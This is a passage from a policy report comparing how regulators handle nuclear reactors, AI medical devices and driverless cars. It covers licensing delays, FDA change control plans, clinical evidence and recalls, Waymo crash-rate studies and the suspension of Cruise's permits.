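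A six-year delay adds £3.6 billion in financing costs at 8% interest and £1.4 billion at 4%. The cost of a regulatory delay therefore depends partly on who lends the money and at what rate. An inexperienced builder can also cause the same delay. Britain built 21 reactors in about a decade in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the UK government. After Sizewell B started up in 1995, 22 years passed before work began at Hinkley Point C, by which time much of the skilled workforce had retired or left. Regulators also lost expertise during those years. Fingleton adds that Britain learns little from one plant to the next because it treats each as a separate project, and that near-monopoly suppliers have little reason to cut costs.

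Supporters of strict regulation say the nuclear industry would not exist without it. Most of the organisations Fingleton consulted stressed how much people trust British regulators, and he considers this trust important to public consent. Even the Nuclear Industry Association's *NIA response to Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce final report*, which criticises costly and bureaucratic processes, praises the standards. These views come mostly from inside the sector, but the argument is plausible. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan, so every operator has an interest in the strict regulation of all the others. The argument has limits, though, because Germany's own strict regulation did not save its industry.

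Akerlof's theory helps to explain why nuclear power fits the optimistic prediction so badly. In his market, the buyer cannot see the quality, so a good certificate produces a sale. A power company can judge a reactor's safety fairly well and worries mainly about its price. The people who worry about safety live nearby and are not the buyers. High assurance may persuade them to allow a reactor, but it does not give anyone a reason to pay for one.

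### Reforms in London and Washington

The British government accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in principle and aims to carry them out by the end of 2027. It plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, shorten safety cases, raise pay for specialist inspectors and create a commission to settle disputes between regulators. Because the package would change strictness, clarity and capacity together, the effects of each will be hard to separate. ONR was due to become the single point of contact on major projects with several regulators early in the process, from March 2026. Any quick improvement on those projects would suggest that poor coordination was causing delay.

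The US Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in June 2024. It reduced the NRC's hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors, gave the commission more freedom in hiring and pay, and told it to license reactors efficiently. In May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order that gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on applications for new reactors and 12 months for applications to keep existing ones running. The order also called for a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules and for staff cuts, though it allowed reactor licensing teams to grow.

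In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety review of a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower plans in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application and well ahead of the original schedule. But the review had already been under way for a year when Trump signed the order, and it covered only permission to build. The reactor needs a separate review before it can operate.

The FDA's experience suggests that deadlines work best with more reviewers, so it is odd to combine an 18-month limit with general staff cuts. Three weeks after the order, Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, Christopher Hanson, which also raises a question about the agency's independence. As in Carpenter and colleagues' model of drug approval, a reactor licence may inspire little confidence if the public sees it as a political decision.

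### AI inside the plant

Operators could use AI to predict when equipment needs maintenance, examine inspection images or guide robots through contaminated buildings. ONR commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to study how to assure such uses. Its *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) finds that both of ONR's tests for software are hard to apply to machine learning.

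Production excellence is difficult to show because developers have not agreed on good practice. As in aviation, engineers cannot trace requirements into a trained model, and retraining it to correct one error may introduce others. Independent testing is also less informative for a trained model than for a conventional program. A conventional program usually treats similar inputs alike, so testers can infer how it will handle cases between the ones they tested, but a model that correctly reads two inspection images may fail on a third that looks much like them. Adelard thinks that in many cases any amount of testing is unlikely to give the confidence expected of conventional software.

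Its main recommendation is to assure the whole system around the model. In the shutdown example, an AI tool might recommend replacing a valve early while the operator kept its fixed inspection dates. A wrong recommendation would then waste a valve. If the operator let the same tool postpone inspections, a wrong recommendation could leave a broken valve in place when the reactor needed it. Adelard is wary of relying on human supervisors because they help only if they can recognise an error and have time to act. Otherwise, they may be there mainly to take the blame.

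Regulators have begun to prepare for AI. ONR and an industry research programme funded a sandbox in 2023, in which participants worked through trial applications without a real licence at stake. Adelard wrote sample safety, security and environmental cases to find out which parts were hardest to argue. In September 2024 ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts published joint principles. The regulators ask developers to consider how much harm a failure of the AI could cause and how much freedom it has to act, and to keep using established safety engineering wherever it applies. Neither the sandbox nor the principles show that an AI system can pass a full review for an important safety function.

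Operators may use AI to prepare safety cases before they use it in reactors. ONR's guidance already tells them to disclose any significant use of AI in drafting or analysis and to check the results. This precaution seems wise after the Nimrod, since a language model can produce impressive-looking pages even faster than a consultant, and Adelard warns that its mistakes are often plausible. Inspectors will need to understand the technology well enough to find those mistakes. But Fingleton reports that, to recover the cost of research and staff training, ONR must link them to technologies it already regulates. It may therefore struggle to pay for expertise in a new kind of AI until an operator wants to use it.

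## AI medical devices: clearing software that changes

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has been authorising software that learns from data for years, while aviation and nuclear regulators are still working out how to assess it. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on the agency's public list by the end of June 2026. New versions of a product can have their own entries, so the number of distinct devices is closer to 1,200. The FDA granted 18 of the authorisations in 2016 and 335 in 2025. About three quarters of the total are in radiology, and a quarter of the total are for scanners and other imaging equipment with AI built in.

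### Three routes to market

The FDA cleared nearly all of these devices (1,553, or 96%) through a route called 510(k), in which the maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. If a new device carries low or moderate risk and has no predicate, the maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a new category that later devices can join. It has done this for 40 AI devices. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, for which the maker must supply evidence that the device is safe and effective. This route accounts for only 21 of the AI authorisations.

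The 510(k) route is quick because reviewers compare a new device with an earlier one, called its predicate, but small differences can add up. As a hypothetical example, if reviewers accepted a series of tools that each found two percentage points fewer tumours than its predicate, the detection rate could fall from 92% to 82% after five generations. The FDA can ask for performance data, which could prevent this. But Alshahrani cites earlier research that traced many AI devices back to predicates without AI, and similarity to such a device is weak evidence about an algorithm.

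The first company in a category does much to establish what evidence the FDA will accept, and its competitors benefit. Of the 40 De Novo decisions, 22 created categories in which the agency later cleared another 181 devices through 510(k).

### Agreeing on updates in advance

A significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. For AI this can be a safety problem, because a company may leave an outdated model in hospitals to avoid the paperwork. To address this, the FDA lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can later make the listed changes without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies to all three authorisation routes.

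Suppose a company sells software that checks brain scans for a blocked artery, a common cause of severe strokes, and alerts a specialist if it finds one. Hospitals start buying a new scanner whose images look slightly different, so the company wants to retrain the algorithm. The company's plan needs three parts, illustrated here with invented details.

| Part of the plan | What the company might write |
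|---|---|
| Description of modifications | We will retrain the algorithm on images from new scanners. The patients, the type of scan and the alert will stay the same. |
| Modification protocol | We will test the new version on patients whose scans it has never processed. The 95% confidence interval for the share of strokes it finds must lie above 87%, both overall and on the new scanner. It may wrongly flag no more than 10% of patients without a blocked artery. |
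| Impact assessment | A missed stroke delays treatment, and a false alarm wastes a specialist's time. We will monitor both and restore the old version if accuracy falls. |

The retrained version finds 368 of the 400 strokes in the test, or 92%. If it finds a share *p* of *n* strokes, the lower end of the confidence interval is roughly

*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

which is 89% here, so the version passes overall. But only 40 of the strokes came from the new scanner. It finds 37 of them, and the lower end for that group is 84%. The company cannot release the update, even though it seems to work as well on the new scanner as on the old ones. At the same accuracy, it would need about 115 strokes from the new scanner to pass.

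The limit on false alarms is there because an algorithm can find more strokes by flagging more patients. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients have a blocked artery. An update that raises the detection rate from 90% to 92% finds one more stroke. If it also raises the false alarm rate among the other 950 patients from 10% to 15%, specialists receive about 48 more needless alerts.

Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the company must follow the plan exactly and make a new submission for any change it doesn't list, such as teaching the stroke tool to recognise bleeding. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, adds that the FDA wants each plan to contain a limited number of specific modifications. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose a lung disease. Its developers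 retrained the model, kept test patients separate from training patients, and had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original device. They also compared the new version with the old one in subgroups of patients.

Few makers have used these plans so far. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had one. The EU's proposed revision of its device law would introduce them too, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that makers of innovative AI often cannot foresee the changes they will want.

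The company runs the test itself and can release the update without an FDA reviewer checking the result first. This is a form of delegation, like Boeing's, except that the regulator agrees on the pass mark beforehand. One weakness is that a company can keep testing new versions until one passes by luck. A version with a true detection rate of exactly 87% of strokes has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If a company tried ten such versions, each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one would pass is 22%. A good plan should therefore specify how many attempts the company may make and require it to record the failures.

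### Why the first device waits longest

A change control plan tells a company in advance what will satisfy the regulator. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied how much this clarity matters when a device first seeks approval. She used FDA records of 847 high-risk devices that went through full premarket approval, all submitted between 1977 and 2007. The FDA puts each device in a product code, a narrow category such as drug-coated stents. Stern compared the first device in each code with the first one submitted after the FDA had approved it. After she controlled for the year, the medical specialty, the company's experience and any priority status, the first device took 7.2 months, or about 34%, longer. Among drugs, by contrast, earlier entrants got slightly quicker reviews.

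Stern found no clear evidence that the delay arises because reviewers need time to understand a new technology. She could separate new technology from new product codes because the FDA sometimes opens a code for a variation on a familiar device, such as a heart defibrillator with a second electrode. She sorted cardiovascular devices into eight families by function. Being first in a family made no measurable difference, and after she accounted for it, being first in a product code still added five to seven months. With only eight families, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

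She then examined four guidance documents in which the FDA set out how it would evaluate particular cardiovascular devices, including stents and heart valves. Average approval times fell by 2.8 to 6.6 months after publication. To allow for other changes, she matched devices covered by guidance with similar devices that had none. By her most cautious estimate, guidance was associated with approval times that were 6.1 months, or 41%, shorter.

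This is some of the better evidence that clarity matters separately from strictness. The devices still needed full approval, and the law still required reasonable assurance that they were safe and effective. But the estimate depends on only 15 devices submitted after the guidance. The FDA also chose when to publish, usually after its reviewers had learned from several approvals what to look for. The guidance appeared between 2008 and 2010, so some slow applications may still have been under review when Stern collected her data. She had ended her main sample in 2007 to avoid that problem. The guidance may also have reduced the evidence companies had to supply, which would be a change in strictness.

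Delay may discourage small companies from entering a market first. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, puts the cost of delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. In an earlier version of the paper, small private firms made up 7% to 17% of first entrants, depending on the definition, and 14% to 23% of followers. The samples were small, and the difference was statistically weak.

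Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, cite the first-device finding to argue that uncertainty disrupts innovation far more than regulation does. Stern's study can't support that comparison, because every device in it faced the same demanding route. Strict testing can help buyers. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared devices in Europe and the United States and found signs that the stricter American requirements produced valuable information, although testing also raised costs and delayed market entry.

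Few AI devices go through full approval, so Stern's figures may not apply to them. A similar delay seems most likely on the De Novo route, because there too the first company applies before anyone has settled what evidence is enough.

### What the files and recalls show

Quick clearance for followers is more of a worry because their files often lack good clinical evidence. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the public files of 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024. For 505 of them (56%) the file reported a clinical performance study, for 218 (24%) it stated that there was none, and the rest did not specify. Of the 505 studies, 193 used existing records, 41 followed patients forward without randomising them, and 12 were randomised. The files did not give a design for the other 259.

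Public files are summaries, so the FDA may have received more than they show. A study of old scans can also be enough for some tools, such as one that measures the volume of a heart chamber. It is less convincing for the stroke tool, whose value depends on whether specialists respond to the alert and treat the patient sooner.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 of the AI devices authorised by early December 2025 to registered trials. Only three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The title somewhat overstates this result, because the search relied on links in FDA summaries and could have missed trials that began after clearance or took place abroad.

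Devices without clinical studies seem to have more recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been involved in 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The higher odds for publicly traded companies might reflect pressure to launch quickly, or simply more units in use and closer monitoring.

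*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, reaches a more cautious conclusion. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But they recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, against 2.1% of software sold alone. A device with hardware can fail in more ways, so its recall may have nothing to do with the algorithm. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges of these estimates overlap almost entirely.

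Recalls are a poor measure of whether an algorithm works, because they depend on someone noticing a fault. An overheating scanner is easy to spot, but a stroke tool may miss slightly more strokes at one hospital for years without anyone noticing.

### A trial of 106,000 women

Radiologists in Sweden have produced much stronger evidence than a 510(k) clearance requires. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI that sorted the images by risk so that one radiologist could read most of them. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

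Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often the ones that screening missed. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial supports the view that AI can save radiologists' time without missing more dangerous cancers, though it has not shown that fewer women die as a result.

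The trial also tested how radiologists and software worked together, which a test on stored images cannot do. But the full results appeared five years after women began joining in 2021, and a developer could release many versions of its software in that time. A change control plan might help if it required each new version to match the trial version on a common set of images.

### Cleared tools that few hospitals use

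Authorisation lets a company sell a device but does not show that anyone uses it. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 11 billion American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for billing codes specific to AI. By then the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices, but only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims. Use was concentrated in richer, metropolitan areas with academic hospitals. Actual use was higher, because claims data omit tools that hospitals pay for from their own budgets, which probably include much of the radiology software.

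Some uncleared tools have spread much further. More than half of American hospitals deployed a sepsis warning model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. In an outside evaluation, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all inpatients. Hospitals adopted it without FDA clearance, and it came with record software that many of them already owned, so convenience may have mattered more to them than a regulator's approval.

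Lack of payment is probably one of the main reasons that cleared tools go unused. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that insurers and investors reward clearance whether or not a device helps patients. That is plausible for the few devices with their own payments. In 2020, for example, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for using stroke-alert software from Viz.ai. A hospital that gets no such payment has to cover the tool's cost some other way, perhaps through savings in reading time.

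Doctors may also worry about blame. If the stroke tool flags a healthy patient and a doctor acts on it, or misses a stroke and the doctor relies on it, a court has to divide responsibility among the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer. FDA clearance does not settle that question or show whether the tool works on a particular hospital's scanners and patients. A careful hospital will want to test it locally, which takes staff and data that smaller hospitals may lack. In terms of Carpenter and colleagues' drug model, clearance on thin evidence leaves doctors' initial uncertainty high, so they have less reason to switch.

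### Fewer staff and lighter rules at the FDA

Industry fees partly fund the FDA's device centre, as they do its drug reviewers, but they did not fully protect the centre from the government's job cuts in 2025. In February the government dismissed some of the centre's reviewers, then asked many of them back about a week later, according to the Associated Press. Authorisations of AI devices nevertheless rose by 43% that year. This does not prove that the agency had staff to spare, since many of those applications arrived before the cuts, and a count of decisions does not measure how long or how careful the reviews were. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA’s list of authorized AI-powered medical devices quietly grows* reports that the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, introduced AI tools inside the agency to shorten scientific reviews. If the tools work, they would add capacity without new staff.

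The FDA was also changing its rules. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their working lives, and in August it updated its guidance on change control plans. Both mainly make the requirements clearer. In January 2026 it loosened the rules by revising its guidance on clinical decision support software, which recommends actions to doctors. It said it would not enforce its device requirements against some products it had previously treated as devices. Software that analyses medical images, such as the stroke tool, still needs authorisation.

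### Britain's Airlock and learner plates

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has tried to learn about AI devices before writing new rules for them. In 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, a sandbox in which companies work through difficult regulatory questions with officials and the National Health Service (NHS). The first round included five technologies, one of which was a service from Newton's Tree that monitors AI tools in hospitals for drops in performance. Taking part does not give a company approval, so the Airlock mainly produces knowledge, including some about what future guidance should contain. Stern's results suggest that such guidance would be most useful if it came before a company sought approval for the first device in a category.

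In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 respondents to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current rules were sufficient. The respondents chose to take part, so the figure does not measure public opinion. *AI in healthcare*, an analysis by the law firm Browne Jacobson, concludes from the same responses that the rules need significant reform but not a complete overhaul.

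In recommendations published in September 2026, an independent commission led by NHS doctors proposes staged authorisation for AI medical devices (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had performed well in practice. The commission compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. It also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices, a public source of safety information and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator.

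Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, says AI has not yet fulfilled its potential in his field because of gaps in the regulatory framework, and he expects better monitoring to give doctors the confidence to use it. His account of his profession's experience is useful evidence, but neither he nor the commission has measured the effect. Under a staged system, the MHRA could measure it by admitting some hospitals to the supervised stage before others and comparing how often doctors used the same tool with and without monitoring.

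However, supervision requires staff. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to introduce AI and monitor it safely. Under staged authorisation, a hospital that lacked these might have to wait for the final decision, and the MHRA would have to base that decision on evidence from the better-equipped hospitals that had used the AI first.

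## Driverless cars: permits, self-certification and safety evidence on the road

The United States, Europe and Britain have quite different rules for similar driverless cars, which makes the rules easier to compare. A driverless car does all the driving within set conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain, such as the surface streets of one city in any weather except snow. Nobody needs to sit behind the wheel, so a regulator has to consider both whether the brakes work and whether the software can drive.

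### Self-certification, permits and type approval

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and a maker declares, without waiting for permission, that its cars comply. NHTSA can later investigate defects and order recalls. None of its standards tests how well software drives, so a company can add a driving system to an ordinary car without federal approval of the software.

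Each US state decides which driverless cars may use its roads. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to offer a service. It needs another permit from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Arizona requires little more than the company's own statement that its cars can obey traffic law, and Texas required no special permit until it passed a law in 2025.

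The federal government is relaxing its rules on equipment while preparing its first rules on driving. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to let highly automated cars do without brake pedals. In a national strategy published in September 2026, the government promised clearer regulation and the first standards for automated driving competence, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would replace much of the state-by-state system with a federal one.

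In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedure for fully automated vehicles. At first it covered only small series of up to 1,500 cars of each type a year, which limited fleet size however safe the cars were.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, record data in each vehicle and monitor performance after launch. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, but the rules set no numerical threshold for this. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the manufacturer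 must instead argue that its system poses no "unreasonable risk". Two approval authorities could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

The UN rules do not automatically change any country's law, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text. China is writing mandatory standards that add more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The starting date is unclear. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The dates may differ because the UN adopted two texts under separate treaties.

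Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which driverless cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Courts already use a similar phrase to decide whether a person drove badly. The Act makes a company legally answerable for how each authorised car drives, and the company commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. Most of the system does not exist yet, and according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, the government still has to produce secondary legislation and guidance, with ministers having been aiming for the second half of 2027.

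### What goes into the safety case

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, describes what a driverless car's safety case should cover. It uses the structure of claims, arguments and evidence found in nuclear safety cases, but adds long lists of hazards and common mistakes for engineers to consider. These include poor training data, badly maintained sensors, confusing encounters with ambulances and the car's behaviour after a crash. The standard does not specify which sensors to use or what crash rate is acceptable.

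The table shows how one small part of such a case might look.

| Part of the case | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | After hitting a person, the car stays still until someone has checked that it is safe to move. |
| Argument | The sensors detect the impact, and if the software is unsure what the car hit, it assumes a person may be underneath. |
| Evidence | Track tests with dummies, simulated impacts from all sides, and records of real crashes |
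| Performance indicator | The number of times a car moves after an impact that could have involved a person, with a target of zero |

The performance indicator lets the company check the claim after launch. If one car moves with a person underneath, the claim is false, even if the fleet's crash rate is still excellent. The company then has to fix the car and find out why the argument was wrong. UL 4600 also calls for an independent assessment.

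Companies do not have to publish their safety cases. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says it checks each new version of its software against its own safety case. Outsiders cannot read that case in full, so they depend largely on crash records to judge whether the cars are safe.

### Fifty million miles compared with human drivers

The most recent large study by researchers outside Waymo is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It examines about 50 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, and compares them with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. The comparison excludes motorways.

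Human drivers do not report many minor crashes, whereas driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from all companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver. The comparison is then

rate ratio = (64 / 50.0) ÷ (901,525 / 221,992) = 0.32

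with all the miles in millions. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68% lower. Because the human sample is so large, nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the number of Waymo crashes, *n*, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly

ratio × e^(±1.96/√*n*)

The formula gives 0.25 to 0.40, which matches the published interval. For crashes with injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), based on only 14 Waymo crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's overall crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate, but the formula gives a range from about 4% to 56% lower. In Austin, Waymo's rate was about 3% higher, but this is very weak evidence because it is based on two crashes.

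The study cannot show whether Waymo prevents deaths. The human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes, counted by vehicle, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three from aviation, Waymo's 50 million miles without a fatal crash show only that its rate is probably below 6 per 100 million miles. Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was below the human rate.

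Waymo's own published figures cover more miles, 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 Waymo would have expected from human drivers. If the expected numbers are treated as exact, the 95% interval for that reduction is about 85% to 99%, and the interval for all injury crashes is about 79% to 85%. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to judge deaths separately.

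Insurance claims provide another test, because they mostly concern crashes for which someone holds the car's operator responsible. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to people driving newer cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the gap. But the injury result rests on only two claims.

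### Which human drivers?

The IIHS and Waymo results agree closely overall, but they differ considerably within each city. The table gives crashes with injuries per million miles.

| City | Humans (IIHS) | Waymo (IIHS) | Difference | Humans (Waymo's figures) | Waymo (Waymo's figures) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 0.25 | 81% lower | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 0.31 | 76% lower | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% lower |
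| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 0.39 | 77% lower | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% lower |
| All cities studied | 1.49 | 0.28 | 81% lower | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% lower |

The human rate of injury crashes for San Francisco is five times higher in Waymo's figures than in IIHS's. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, while IIHS used a wider urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo also assumes that people do not report 32% of injury crashes, which raises the human rate by almost half. For its own cars, Waymo counts every alleged injury to anyone in a crash, whereas IIHS left out crashes that a reasonable person probably would not have reported. Both approaches are defensible, but a regulator that set a pass mark for San Francisco alone would have to choose one.

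Empty cars make the injury figures for driverless cars look somewhat better. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used federal reports from all operators to estimate the effect. Among fairly serious crashes, 66% of those with human drivers caused an injury, compared with 28% of those with driverless cars and 44% when the driverless car had someone in it. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in injuries per crash. They do not affect the finding that Waymo has fewer crashes. Jang also found that in rear-end crashes the driverless car was much more often the one that was hit.

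The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Britain's Act and the UN rules set the standard at a careful or competent driver, and none of these crash-rate studies measures cars against that standard. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that beating the average does not make a car "safe", but consider it a useful baseline. Waymo has compared its software with a simulated driver who is sober and always attentive, which is closer to the British test, but nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state.

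Crash rates also miss other problems. A car that blocks a fire engine, for example, may never appear in a crash database. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that in July 2026 federal officials told developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes public concern over traffic jams on 4 July and cars that malfunctioned in a power cut.

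Nobody can repeat the IIHS comparison for other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Three researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions, many partly blacked out. Requiring companies to report mileage would cost them little, since they already record it, and would let regulators check more operators without hiring many more staff.

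### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let both companies charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour, despite objections from the fire department. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over to the kerb. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and left her with serious injuries.

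Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to show the full video, but that poor internet connections had probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly. The staff already knew about the dragging and did not mention it.

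The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The Public Utilities Commission also suspended its permit. Both decisions applied only in California, but two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a crash, and its chief executive resigned.

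Cruise later paid federal and state penalties of about $2.1 million, most of them for incomplete or false reports. The fines hardly mattered to a company on which General Motors had already spent more than $10 billion. The suspension did much more damage because it took away Cruise's most important market. As with drug approval, a company has a much stronger reason to be honest with a regulator that can keep its product off the market than with one that can only fine it.

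Cruise failed for commercial reasons as well as because of the suspension. It returned to the road in other states in 2024 with human drivers supervising the cars. General Motors ended the robotaxi business that December, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. A profitable business might have survived the suspension, but without it, Cruise would have had more time to become profitable.

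The case also shows a limit of permits, since the regulators needed accurate information from Cruise both to grant them and to decide when to suspend them. California had reviewed Cruise before the crash and allowed it to expand. Teoh and colleagues later identified 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a person might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023, but without published mileage they could not tell whether that was a high rate.

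### Did the suspension protect trust in Waymo?

Akerlof's theory of hidden quality suggests that if people cannot tell safe operators from unsafe ones, a bad crash by one company may put them off every operator. The DMV suspended Cruise but left Waymo's permits in place, which signalled that it considered the two companies different.

Any setback to Waymo was brief. Its cars drove 2.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco in 2023 and 13.5 million in 2024. But Waymo had also lost its main competitor and, in June 2024, opened its service to everyone in the city. Mileage depends on how many cars a company puts on the road as well as on how much passengers trust them, so these figures are only indirect evidence of trust.

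Teoh and colleagues write that the Cruise crash and a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, both reduced public confidence. But national surveys by the motoring organisation AAA do not show an obvious drop after the Cruise crash. In early 2023, 68% of American drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, compared with 66% in early 2024, a few months after the crash, and 61% a year later. Perhaps the suspension reassured people, or perhaps most Americans never heard of the crash or were already too worried for it to make much difference.

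A better test would survey residents of San Francisco and of a city where a similar crash led to no suspension, asking about each company before and after the crash. No such study seems to exist. Arizona also suspended only one company, Uber, after the 2018 death and let Waymo continue, so it can't serve as the comparison. The evidence shows only that suspending one operator did not stop another from growing.

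### Do light rules explain where the cars are?

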